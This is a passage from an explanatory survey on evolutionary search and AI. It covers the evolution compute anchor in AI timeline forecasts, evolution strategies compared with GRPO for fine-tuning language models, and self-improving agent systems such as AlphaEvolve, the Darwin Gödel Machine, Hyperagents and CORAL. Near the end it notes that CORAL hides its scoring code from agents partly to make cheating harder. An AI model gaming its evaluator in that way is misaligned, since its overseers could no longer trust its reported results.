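Both totals leave out the computation needed to simulate an environment. Sempere argues that this is a mistake, because what a neuron does depends on what the animal senses, and a computer would have to simulate something for it to sense. Natural evolution took place in the physical world, so it didn't need a simulated one. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, by comparison, had to keep track of the board as well as run its network.

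The amount of computation depends on how detailed the simulated world has to be. Sempere notes that a computer that can run the game *Minecraft* performs about 500 billion FLOPS, while the British government was paying £1.2 billion for a supercomputer of 60 million billion FLOPS to forecast the weather, which covers only the atmosphere. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2023 draft review by Ahuja and Schmidt, estimates how much computation such machines would perform over a billion years. The totals are about 5 × 10^27 FLOP for the *Minecraft* computer and about 4 × 10^29 FLOP for an older atmospheric simulator, both negligible compared with 10^41 FLOP.

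But that is enough for only one small world, and Cotra's estimate includes 10^21 worms. If each worm needed its own *Minecraft*, the worlds would take fifty million times as much computation as the brains, and the total would rise to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP. A shared world would take much less. If the environment got as much computation as the brains, the total would only double, and each square metre of the Earth's surface would get about 20 billion FLOPS, or one *Minecraft* computer for every 25 square metres. The environment could therefore add little to the total or make up most of it, depending on how much of it the animals can share and how realistic it is.

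The most demanding approach is to simulate every atom. Ahuja and Schmidt report a blogger's calculation that assumes one operation per second for each atom in ten billion people, then multiplies by a million to cover other organisms and their surroundings. The total is 10^60 FLOP. They point out that this is probably much too low, because atoms interact and the computation required grows faster than the number of atoms.

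Shulman and Bostrom doubt that so much realism is necessary. They think an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. They note that AI programs already develop in simple games and in worlds made only of mathematical symbols. A commenter replying to Sempere on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, likewise imagines AI systems playing fairly simple games for an enormously long time. Using the real world instead of a simulation would not help, because robots acting in real time might take millions of years to repeat important stages of evolution.

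The case for a simple world is plausible, but evolution supports it less directly. Natural selection produced intelligence on a planet full of weather, predators and other minds, and nobody knows whether it would do so in a tournament of simple games. Ahuja and Schmidt ran into this problem when they tried to find the least detailed world in which intelligence might evolve. They gave up after about fifteen hours, partly because an estimate for a reduced world would no longer be based on what evolution actually needed.

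Ahuja and Schmidt turned instead to a method proposed by the forecaster Ege Erdil, which treats the Earth as a computer with a limited supply of energy. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. Erdil divided the planet's yearly energy budget by that minimum, then made large deductions because real systems work far above the limit and most of the energy never goes into anything like computation. He got 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the energy efficiency of the human body, which gave 2 × 10^40 FLOP, or of the human brain, which gave 6 × 10^40. Both results are slightly below Cotra's figure.

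These calculations limit how much information processing could have taken place on Earth, but not how much computation it would take to repeat it. As Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge, simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself. The calculations therefore make 10^41 a more believable figure for the brains, but they don't settle how much computation the world around them would require. Erdil also suggested adding up to six orders of magnitude in case the Earth was an unusually lucky planet.

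### What became of the anchor as a forecast

Cotra gave the evolution anchor 10% of the weight in her forecast, and set aside another 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were too low. The anchor served mainly as a soft upper limit rather than as her best guess. Even someone who distrusted every comparison with a single human brain might accept that a search as large as evolution's would be enough. Sempere had found the anchor persuasive for this reason. The missing environment weakened the argument for him, but he thought most readers should lengthen their timelines by only 0.1% to 10%. Holden Karnofsky defended the wider method in similar terms in his essay *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

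The anchor is a reasonable upper limit on the computation gradient training might need, since gradient training has already achieved a good deal with a tiny fraction of evolution's computation. It is a much poorer limit for selection itself, because a developer who reran evolution would also have to spend computation on simulating the environment, and might not be as lucky as the Earth was.

Cotra's overall forecast put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050. According to Astral Codex Ten, this now looks about twenty years too late, mostly because of her assumptions about algorithms. Based on one study of image recognition, she had expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year. Later data showed efficiency tripling every year. In 2025, John Crox put the newer growth rates into Tom Davidson's model, which is descended from Cotra's, and its date for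 artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030.

The evolution anchor contributed little to the error. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and a version of the model that keeps only a human-sized brain planning over hours or days gives almost the same dates. The review lists the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's figure was 10^41. Marius Hobbhahn, who now leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had already cut the evolution anchor's weight to 3% because he considered evolutionary algorithms inefficient.

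Forecasters have mostly stopped using the anchor, though no one has tested it. Ahuja and Schmidt wrote that biological anchors had become less informative than two years earlier, because forecasters could now extrapolate from the measured progress of AI systems and had less need of a starting guess from biology. That progress came from training much larger networks with better methods, so it doesn't show how much computation selection would need to produce the same abilities.

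## How does selection work on neural networks, and when does it rival gradient training?

A round of selection gives much less information about how to change a network's weights than a gradient does. But since 2025, selection has matched gradient-based methods on some language-model tasks, mostly when it started from a model that gradient training had already made capable.

### How much one round gains

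Animal breeders predict the effect of selection with the breeder's equation, R = h²S. S is the selection differential, the difference between the chosen parents' average score and the whole population's. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in scores that offspring inherit. R is the response, the rise in the average score from one generation to the next.

Suppose a population of networks scores 100 on average, and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The best 10% average about 117.5, so S is about 17.5. If luck in the test accounts for half of the variation, the heritability is 0.5, and the next generation averages about 108.8, a gain of 8.8 points in one round.

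The gain from each round of selection is proportional to the spread of scores, and selection reduces that spread. Suppose 1,000 networks take a test that involves no luck, and each round refills the population with exact copies of the best 10%. The first round raises the average by about 17.5 points and leaves 100 different designs. The second adds about 9 points and leaves ten, and the third adds about 6 and leaves one. Selection then stalls until mutation supplies new variants, and most random changes to a good network make it worse.

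### How much information selection supplies

Choosing one of N candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits of information. Picking the best of 1,024 networks gives 10 bits, and doubling the population adds only one more. For a network with a billion weights, a gradient supplies a billion numbers, for roughly three times the arithmetic of running the network once. Many of them are noisy or redundant, but the difference is still enormous. (As with Turing's experimenter, a language model that proposes informed changes can narrow it.)

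*The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) describes a similar result for living populations. J. B. S. Haldane showed that the number of deaths needed to spread a gene variant through a whole population doesn't depend on how strongly selection favours it. Motoo Kimura then pointed out that this number measures the information the population gains. If one individual in 1,024 starts out with the variant, the gain is 10 bits, whether the spread takes ten generations or a thousand. The rule holds for asexual populations but fails when recombination mixes genes from different parents.

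*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) quotes the physicist David MacKay's estimates of how much difference recombination makes in a model population with a genome of G bits. The population gains at most about one bit per generation with mutation alone, but can gain on the order of √G bits with recombination, or about 10,000 bits for a genome of 100 million. The square root comes from the breeder's equation. If each bit adds independently to fitness, the spread in fitness is proportional to √G, and recombination keeps restoring that spread by reshuffling the bits.

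Worden earlier derived a much lower limit, typically a few bits per generation for all the genetic information expressed in an organism. He maintains that this limit holds even with sexual reproduction. Even MacKay's higher figure is small compared with a gradient that has a billion entries.

### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy learns from the losing candidates as well as the winners. It keeps one central network and, in each round, makes N copies with small random changes to every weight. It scores the copies, then moves the central network towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly:

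θ_new = θ + α × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N) / N

Here θ is the list of the central network's weights. Each ε is a list of random numbers, one per weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Copy n has the weights θ + σεₙ, where σ sets the size of the changes. Zₙ is that copy's score, rescaled so that the scores in each round have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. α sets the step size.

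In the smallest case, a network with one weight has two copies, with ε equal to +1 and −1. If the copy with the larger weight scores better, the Z values are also +1 and −1. The product of Z and ε is then +1 for both copies, so the central weight rises by α. With more copies and weights, the sum works somewhat like recombination, because useful changes from different copies all contribute to the next network.

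On average, the update follows the slope of a smoothed score, which is the average score of the networks in a small cloud around the central one. This works even where the original score has no slope. For example, if a network's answers are marked only as right or wrong, a tiny change to one weight usually leaves its score unchanged, but the average over the cloud can still rise gradually.

### Why noise grows with the number of weights

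A copy's score doesn't show which of its changes helped, so the formula moves every weight, including those that don't affect the score. For such a weight, the average of N random products has a variance of 1/N, so each round adds α²/N to the variance of its position. Over T rounds and d weights, the expected squared distance the network drifts is therefore α²Td/N.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) derived this formula in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* and tested it on a language model with about 4 billion weights. With their settings (α = 0.00075, 30 copies and 100 rounds per task), the formula predicts a drift of about 87 after one task and 173 after four, and they measured 87.28 and 173.00. A gradient-based method that reached similar accuracy moved the weights by only 1.00 and 1.84. In a simplified case where the score changes linearly with the weights, their analysis implies that less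 than one part in 100 million of the squared movement follows the gradient.

The network can still improve, because useful movements add up while random ones partly cancel. After T rounds, movement in a consistently rewarded direction is proportional to T, while random movement in any one direction is proportional only to √T. Random movement in the other directions does little harm as long as those directions don't affect the task.

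The number of directions that matter may be small. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) studied fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model, one that has already learned from a large body of text, to a task. They found that adjusting a small number of settings, each of which changes many weights at once, could work as well as adjusting all the weights separately.

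Large networks also need smaller changes to each weight. A random change of typical size σ to each of d weights has a total length of about σ√d, so going from 1,000 weights to 4 billion at the same σ makes it 2,000 times as long. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues proved in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) that, for a broad class of score functions, the update converges to the ordinary gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as networks grow. If σ shrinks more slowly, the update can diverge.

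### Selecting among networks that also learn

Population-based training, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, uses gradients to train the weights and selection to tune settings that gradients can't easily optimize, such as the learning rate. The learning rate determines how far each gradient step moves the weights. Training takes too long if the rate is too low and becomes unstable if it is too high.

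An engineer might train twenty networks side by side, each with a different learning rate. Every few thousand steps, the engineer replaces the four worst networks with copies of the four best, including their learning rates, then raises or lowers each copied rate by 20%. Gradient training then continues. Unlike animals, the copies inherit everything the originals learned.

Each round of selection supplies only a few bits of information, which help much more in tuning a handful of settings than in tuning a billion weights. The learning rate can also change during training, so the population may find a schedule that works better than any fixed value. But the method takes twenty training runs instead of one, and it favours settings that raise scores soon, which may not be the best for the whole run.

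### From small networks to language models

Current work on evolution strategies grew out of a revival in 2017. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, credit OpenAI researchers with first scaling the method to deep networks. In control tasks and games, the method performed comparably to reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system on rewards for its actions, but needed more samples. Researchers at Uber evolved networks with up to about 4 million weights by mutation and selection alone. Other Uber researchers trained a network of about 3 million weights with an evolution strategy and found that a large enough population could approximate gradient training.

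These networks were tiny by current standards. Accounts of the population sizes differ. Qiu and colleagues give 10,000 for the OpenAI experiments, while Sarkar and colleagues give a maximum of 1,440. Researchers generally assumed that selection could not train networks with billions of weights.

On language models, researchers mostly compare evolution strategies with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, one model answers the same question several times and a program scores the answers. Gradient training then makes the words of the above-average answers more likely. An evolution strategy instead tries slightly different versions of the model.

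Selection and GRPO are more evenly matched than the billion-to-one comparison suggests. A right-or-wrong mark has no gradient, so GRPO also has to learn by trial and error, and it may get only one mark for a thousand-word answer. It can still use the gradient of an answer's probability to change the weights and make that answer more likely, but this gradient doesn't identify which words made the answer right.

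### The 2025 results

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of seven Qwen and Llama models, each with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, on Countdown, a task that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 103 from 25, 4 and 3. They used only 30 altered copies of each model per round, and suggest that low intrinsic dimension may explain why so few were enough. Each copy always output its most likely next word, so differences in score came only from the changed weights.

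The evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with about 21 for the RL method GRPO and 17.9 for PPO, an older RL method. The 3-billion-weight Qwen model went from 10.0% to 60.5%, while GRPO reached 32.5% at best. The smallest Qwen model went from 0.1% to 14.4%, and GRPO hardly improved it. All methods used the same number of training evaluations. The researchers tuned the RL methods separately for each model but used the same settings for every evolution run.

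Sarkar and colleagues developed EGGROLL, a method that makes large populations faster to run. An ordinary evolution strategy needs a separate random number for every weight in every copy. EGGROLL builds each copy's changes to a table of weights from two short lists of random numbers, so a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns needs 8,192 random numbers per copy instead of 16.8 million. The weighted sum over many copies can still have a more complex pattern than any single copy's changes. For billion-weight models with large populations, training ran about a hundred times faster than with an ordinary evolution strategy.

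The simplification adds little noise. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that it increases the variance of the update by 0.098% at a width of 4,096, assuming the score is locally linear. They also tested a version that scores each random change once instead of twice. It did significantly better in eleven of fourteen comparisons with equal training time, on models with up to 14 billion weights, and significantly worse in none.

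On Countdown, EGGROLL brought a 1.5-billion-weight model to 35% accuracy, while GRPO reached 23% on the same hardware in the same time. EGGROLL also raised a 14-billion-weight model's score from 13% to 30% on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 problems. On a third, harder set, the score rose only from 11% to 13%. Sarkar and colleagues couldn't run GRPO on the larger model because GRPO needed too much memory, so there is no direct comparison for those gains.

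Most of these models were RWKV models, which use little memory for each answer and so leave room for many copies. One processor could generate 1,024 answers at once with EGGROLL but only 64 with GRPO. When Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design, the two methods performed about equally, so some of EGGROLL's advantage may come from using RWKV.

### Replications and criticism

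The large lead that Qiu and colleagues reported has not held up well. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two small models and four tasks, using the original evolution code and a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons. Hoy and colleagues used a larger model and found the evolution strategy slightly ahead on all four of their tasks after 300 rounds, though after 100 rounds it trailed GRPO on chemistry. All three studies include Countdown:

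| Study | Model | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 37.6% | 15.2% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | 74.5% | 78.6% |

On the Llama model, evolution scored nearly the same in the original study and the replication, but GRPO scored more than twice as high in the replication. That suggests the original GRPO baseline was weak. Abdi and colleagues mention differences in implementation, settings and evaluation as possible causes of the gap. They describe the evolution strategy as within 3 or 4 points of GRPO, but their own Llama result on Countdown is 22 points behind.

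They also found that the evolution strategy damaged abilities the model already had. While the Qwen model trained on Countdown, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by about 10% from its best level. Most of the drop came after the Countdown score had stopped improving. When Hoy and colleagues trained their model on four tasks in turn, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy but rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On an instruction-following test, its score rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 points with GRPO.

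Random drift plausibly explains the forgetting. The fitness function doesn't constrain weights that don't affect Countdown, but other tasks may depend on them. But Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that drift necessarily causes forgetting. The weights of their evolved models moved 41 to 44 times as far as those of the GRPO models, yet the evolved models largely kept their abilities on other tasks. When they undid the smallest changes, which made up 78% to 93% of the changed weights, performance on the training task stayed broadly the same.

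Ba and colleagues blame the earlier result on overfitting, since Abdi and colleagues trained on only 200 examples. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task, so the same explanation might apply to their MMLU result. Stopping early also seems to help. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, models trained for 300 rounds per task lost much more of their earlier skills than those trained for 100.

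### One answer or many

Ba and colleagues also compared the methods at equal computation. GRPO gained more when a model had one try at each problem, but the evolution strategy did better when the model had 32 tries and needed only one correct answer. With one try, a 1.5-billion-weight model rose from 47.7% on mathematics problems to 52.9% with GRPO and 49.9% with evolution. With 32 tries, it rose from 77.4% to 78.0% with GRPO and 78.9% with evolution.

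GRPO tends to concentrate a model on the kinds of answer that have already worked, so the model may stop producing rarer correct ones. After GRPO training on simpler arithmetic problems, 15 of 18 results were worse than the starting model's at both 16 and 32 tries. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) reports that evolution strategies perform about as well as RL on reasoning tasks and keep a wider range of solutions.

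The differences are small, and the evolution strategy didn't always help. The average score with one try fell from 60.1% to 59.6% on the largest model Ba and colleagues tested, which has 7 billion weights. A broader spread of answers is most useful when a program can check many attempts and pick out a correct one, as with code or formal proofs. Someone who needs a single reliable answer would usually do better with GRPO.

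### When selection is competitive

Evolution strategies are most likely to rival gradient training when a long attempt receives only a single score, or when the system contains steps that can't be differentiated. Gradient training has a much larger advantage when each part of the output has a known target, as when a language model learns to predict text and has a target for every word.

Selection also needs tests that use few resources and can run in parallel. The copies in a round don't depend on one another, and each machine can recreate the others' random changes from a short number called a seed, so the machines only have to exchange scores. In ordinary gradient training across several machines, they have to combine long lists of corrections. An evolution strategy also doesn't store the intermediate results that a gradient calculation needs, which leaves memory for more copies. These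 advantages matter much less if each test is slow or expensive, as with a physical robot.

Whether selection rivals gradient training probably depends most on the starting model. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) tested a single round of selection on pretrained models with up to 8 billion weights. The method made 5,000 random variants, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by vote. With equal training computation, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and a full evolution strategy. Choosing 50 variants out of 5,000 conveys only about 400 bits, so nearly all of the ability must already have been in the pretrained model.

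Part of the improvement came from better formatting of answers, and the vote requires 50 times as much computation per answer. Even so, Gan and Isola found that the share of random changes that improved a Qwen model rose clearly with the model's size, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Good changes were extremely rare around small or untrained models. Ba and colleagues found a related trend, that larger models needed fewer copies per round. Using 16 copies instead of 64 lowered reward by 3.5 percentage points for a 0.5-billion-weight model, but by only 0.3 for a 3-billion-weight model.

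In a well-trained large model, so many changes to the weights are useful that a small random sample is likely to include some. Random search can therefore get easier with more weights, contrary to the usual expectation, even though noise grows with the number of weights.

Starting from scratch takes far more computation. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small, randomly initialized language model whose weights were all 8-bit whole numbers, a format that ordinary gradient training doesn't handle well. With 1,048,576 copies per round, it reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text. A transformer with the same number of layers and the same width, trained by a basic gradient method, reached 3.58. The two networks differed in design and number format, so this doesn't show that selection is the better training method. Training the evolved model took about 180 times as many processor-hours.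 The much larger models in the reasoning experiments had all learned language by gradient training before selection began.

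## What have populations of programs and agents revised by language models achieved?

A language model can make the changes on which selection acts by rewriting part of a program that has scored well. A test then scores the new version. Since 2023, searches of this kind have set records on several open problems in mathematics, saved Google 0.7% of its computing resources, and more than doubled the scores of some coding agents. But in one comparison at equal cost, simpler methods that ignored the candidates' scores until the end did about as well. Much of the success therefore seems to come from the language model and the people who set up the problem.

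### From random changes to informed ones

In one problem, 26 circles must fit into a unit square without overlapping, with the sum of their radii as large as possible. Each candidate is a program that prints the circles' centres and radii. A random change to the program's text, such as deleting a bracket or swapping two letters, nearly always stops it from running. Older evolutionary algorithms avoided this by allowing only certain changes, such as swapping one complete expression for another, but they still chose among those changes at random. A language model can base a change on what the program does. If the program places the circles in fixed rings, for example, the model can replace the rings with a routine that shifts the circles little by little until no radius can grow.

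The language model does the job that Turing gave to his human experimenter. Selection still supplies only a few bits of information per round, but the model's edits carry far more because it has already learned from an enormous amount of code and mathematics. Searches with language models can therefore make progress with tens or hundreds of candidates, while EGGROLL needed about a million copies per round to train a small language model from scratch.

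### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) used a language model to write new versions of a single function and found a new and provably correct result on an open scientific problem. AlphaEvolve, which the company announced in May 2025, can revise whole programs.

The user first supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator. The starting program is typically a naive solution, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the system. The evaluator serves as the fitness function. For the circles, it would check that none overlap or stick out of the square, then add up the radii.

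AlphaEvolve then picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them into a prompt with the user's description. Two of Google's Gemini models read the prompt and propose changes to the code. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the faster model, Flash, supplies a wide range of ideas, and the more powerful one, Pro, supplies fewer but better ones. AlphaEvolve runs the new programs, scores them with the evaluator, and adds the best working ones to its database, where it finds parents for the next cycle.

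If the database kept only the highest-scoring programs, it would soon fill with near-copies of one another. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two standard remedies. In an island model, several populations evolve mostly separately, so a single successful design can't take over all of them at once. MAP-Elites groups programs by features such as length or complexity and keeps the best in each group. A long program with a promising idea then competes only with other long programs, so it can survive even if a short one scores slightly higher.

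### What AlphaEvolve found

Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. One improvement concerned the kissing number, the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, which set a new lower bound.

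AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it at two levels reduces 64 to 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. It did this by using selection to improve a program that searches for multiplication methods with gradients, and the successful version took 15 successive changes.

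Google DeepMind also reports savings in Google's own computing. A scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve wrote for the company's data centres recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and had been in use for over a year by May 2025. Another program sped up an important operation in the training of Gemini by 23%, which shortened the training by 1%. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used routine, by up to 32.5%, and removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's forthcoming AI chips.

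Making one operation much faster may shorten training only slightly. A 23% speed-up cuts an operation's running time by about 19% (1 − 1/1.23). If this shortened training by only 1%, the operation must have taken up about 5% of the total, so even an infinitely fast version could have saved no more than that. Still, the improvement helped to train the family of models that power AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind also says that optimizing such operations now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

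Anyone can check the mathematical results, but the figures for data centres and training come from Google. All the results come from problems where a program can score an answer.

People also do more of the work than the description of the cycle suggests. Google DeepMind says it set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours, but the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent many months working out hidden constraints and adjusting what was rewarded before the search led to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true, because an evaluator may take only hours to write, while discovering that it rewards the wrong thing may take much longer.

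### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The same kind of search can improve an AI agent, which consists of a language model and a harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model). Since the harness is a program, a coding agent can edit its own harness.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests. The system starts from one simple coding agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. Every working descendant joins an archive, and any agent in the archive can become a parent.

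An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. Suppose, for simplicity, that the chance is proportional to the score divided by one plus the number of children. An agent that scores 40% and has three children gets a weight of 10, while a childless agent that scores 30% gets a weight of 30. The search thus spends more effort on good agents it has hardly explored, and no agent's chance falls to zero.

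The chosen parent reads its own test logs and proposes a feature that might have helped. It then receives the proposal as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on a copy of its own code. The modified copy, called the child, first attempts ten tasks, and the system discards it if it can no longer edit code. Survivors attempt 50 more tasks on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, and the most successful attempt 200 in total. Testing in stages limits the effort used on poor candidates.

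Over 80 rounds, each adding one new agent, the success rate on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agents had learned to view files by line and to replace only the relevant text. They also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose among them. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost a significant amount in language model fees.

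The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection, but 30.7% on the full set. The top scorer among many agents on a small test is usually lucky as well as good, so its score tends to fall on a larger test. The breeder's equation accounts for the same effect.

### What the archive and self-modification add

Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with one part removed at a time. In one version, the original agent made all the changes, so better tools helped later agents solve tasks but not design their successors. This version improved at first and then levelled off. Another version had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change handicapped all later agents. Both versions did worse than the full system on both benchmarks.

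The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent suggests why the archive helped. Two of its ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. A search that built only on the current best agent would have discarded them and lost their descendants.

The evolved harness also worked in settings that played no part in its selection:

| Test | Model in the agent | Harness evolved on | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
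|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | SWE-bench | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the original harness but clearly better in the evolved one, so a poor harness can evidently hide the difference between two models. The agent evolved on SWE-bench did nearly as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot, but the Polyglot agent gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. All of these tests involve programming, so they don't show whether the improvement would extend to other tasks.

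### Better use of the population

An agent's own score may be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Suppose one agent scores 40% and its children average 35%, while another scores 35% and its children average 45%. The second is probably the better line to continue. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore rates the promise of a line by the performance of an agent and its descendants together, according to *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026).

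Yan and colleagues studied another source of waste. In one run of an existing method, Group-Evolving Agents, the best agent failed nine out of 60 tasks that other agents in the population had solved, so no single agent had inherited everything the population had learned. Their method compares the records of every agent that attempted a task before it proposes a change. For one task, 17 agents had produced six correct repairs, ten empty files and one file containing only tests. After this comparison, the method proposed that the next agent check that it had written a repair before it stopped.

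This method reached 72.1% on SWE-bench and 96.7% on Polyglot, 3.2 and 5.9 points more than Group-Evolving Agents reached with the same models and number of rounds. It also used 36% and 59% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Group-Evolving Agents still solved over 90% of Polyglot, three times the share that the Darwin Gödel Machine solved in 2025. The 2026 experiments also used newer models, so these scores don't show how much of that difference came from better evolution.

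### Improving the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on selecting agents for the same skill they need to modify a harness. That skill is coding, so better agents tend to make better changes. An agent selected for writing poetry would not have this advantage. The step that turns test results into instructions for the next change is fixed, and people wrote it with coding in mind.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed this restriction in *Hyperagents* (March 2026). A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work that the test scores, with a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. The team tried the system on coding, on predicting whether conferences accepted research papers, and on writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. They ran each method five times and reported the median.

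In coding, the gains were similar to the earlier system's. On paper review, the median score on new papers rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing hand-built reviewer. But the starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and the first gains came from fixing that. One of the system's notes lists an agent's accuracy as 63%, with 38% of acceptances and 88% of rejections right. These figures imply that about half the papers were accepted, so random guessing would have scored around 50%. The improvement in judgment was therefore closer to 20 points than to 70.

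On the robot task, the search favored reward functions that taught the robot to walk, but the final test required one that taught it to raise its body as high as possible. The score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. Many of the reward functions taught the robot to jump, which walking doesn't require. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored zero on both paper review and the robot task. After people rewrote its instructions for each task, it scored 59% on paper review and 0.348 on the robot task, and the remaining difference from hyperagents was not statistically significant.

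Removing either the archive or the ability to modify the meta agent left the median paper-review score at zero. On the robot task, the median score fell to 0.116 without the archive and 0.213 without self-modification.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a hyperagent could become better at making improvements in general. They froze meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, then gave them 50 rounds to improve an agent that grades answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. The evolved meta agents raised the score from zero to 62%, while the original meta agent left it at zero. Moving only the evolved task agents to the new problem raised the score by just 10 points. Most of the skill that transferred was in the meta agents, which had given themselves a record of past scores and a memory for lessons.

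This is the most direct evidence in this line of work that a system can get better at improving. But the starting grader failed because of its output format, and the evolved meta agents may have gained much of their lead by fixing that problem early. The advantage also faded with more time. After 200 rounds with self-modification on, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

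### Letting agents run the search

In AlphaEvolve, a fixed procedure selects the parents and the programs to keep, while the language model only proposes edits. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, April 2026) gives most of these decisions to the agents. An agent chooses which earlier attempts to read, when to run its own tests and when to submit a program for scoring. Several agents can work at once and share a folder of past attempts, notes and reusable tools. The system reminds them to write down what they have learned, and to reconsider their approach if they stop making progress. The agents can't see the code that scores their programs, partly to make cheating harder.

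Qu and colleagues compared CORAL with three fixed evolutionary methods, all using Claude Opus 4.6. A single CORAL agent had the best or joint best score on all 11 tasks in mathematics and computer systems. On most tasks, CORAL also needed far fewer evaluations. Qu and colleagues report new records on eight tasks, but only six are visible in the paper's rounded scores.

The largest difference appeared on an Anthropic exercise to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. The program starts at 147,734 cycles, and the best known result had been 1,363.

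| Method | Evaluations | Best result (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve, a fixed evolutionary search | 363 | 2,740 |
| CORAL, one agent | 56 | 1,350 |
| CORAL, four agents | 596 | 1,103 |

When Qu and colleagues stopped the single agent from keeping notes and tools, its best result worsened from 1,350 to 1,601 cycles. About a third of the four agents' attempts built on another agent's program, and those attempts produced two thirds of the new records. Four agents that shared their work did better than the best of four that worked alone on all three tasks where Qu and colleagues compared them. Both groups had the same number of agents, but not necessarily the same number of evaluations. The four cooperating agents made 596 evaluations on the processor task, more than ten times as many as the single agent.

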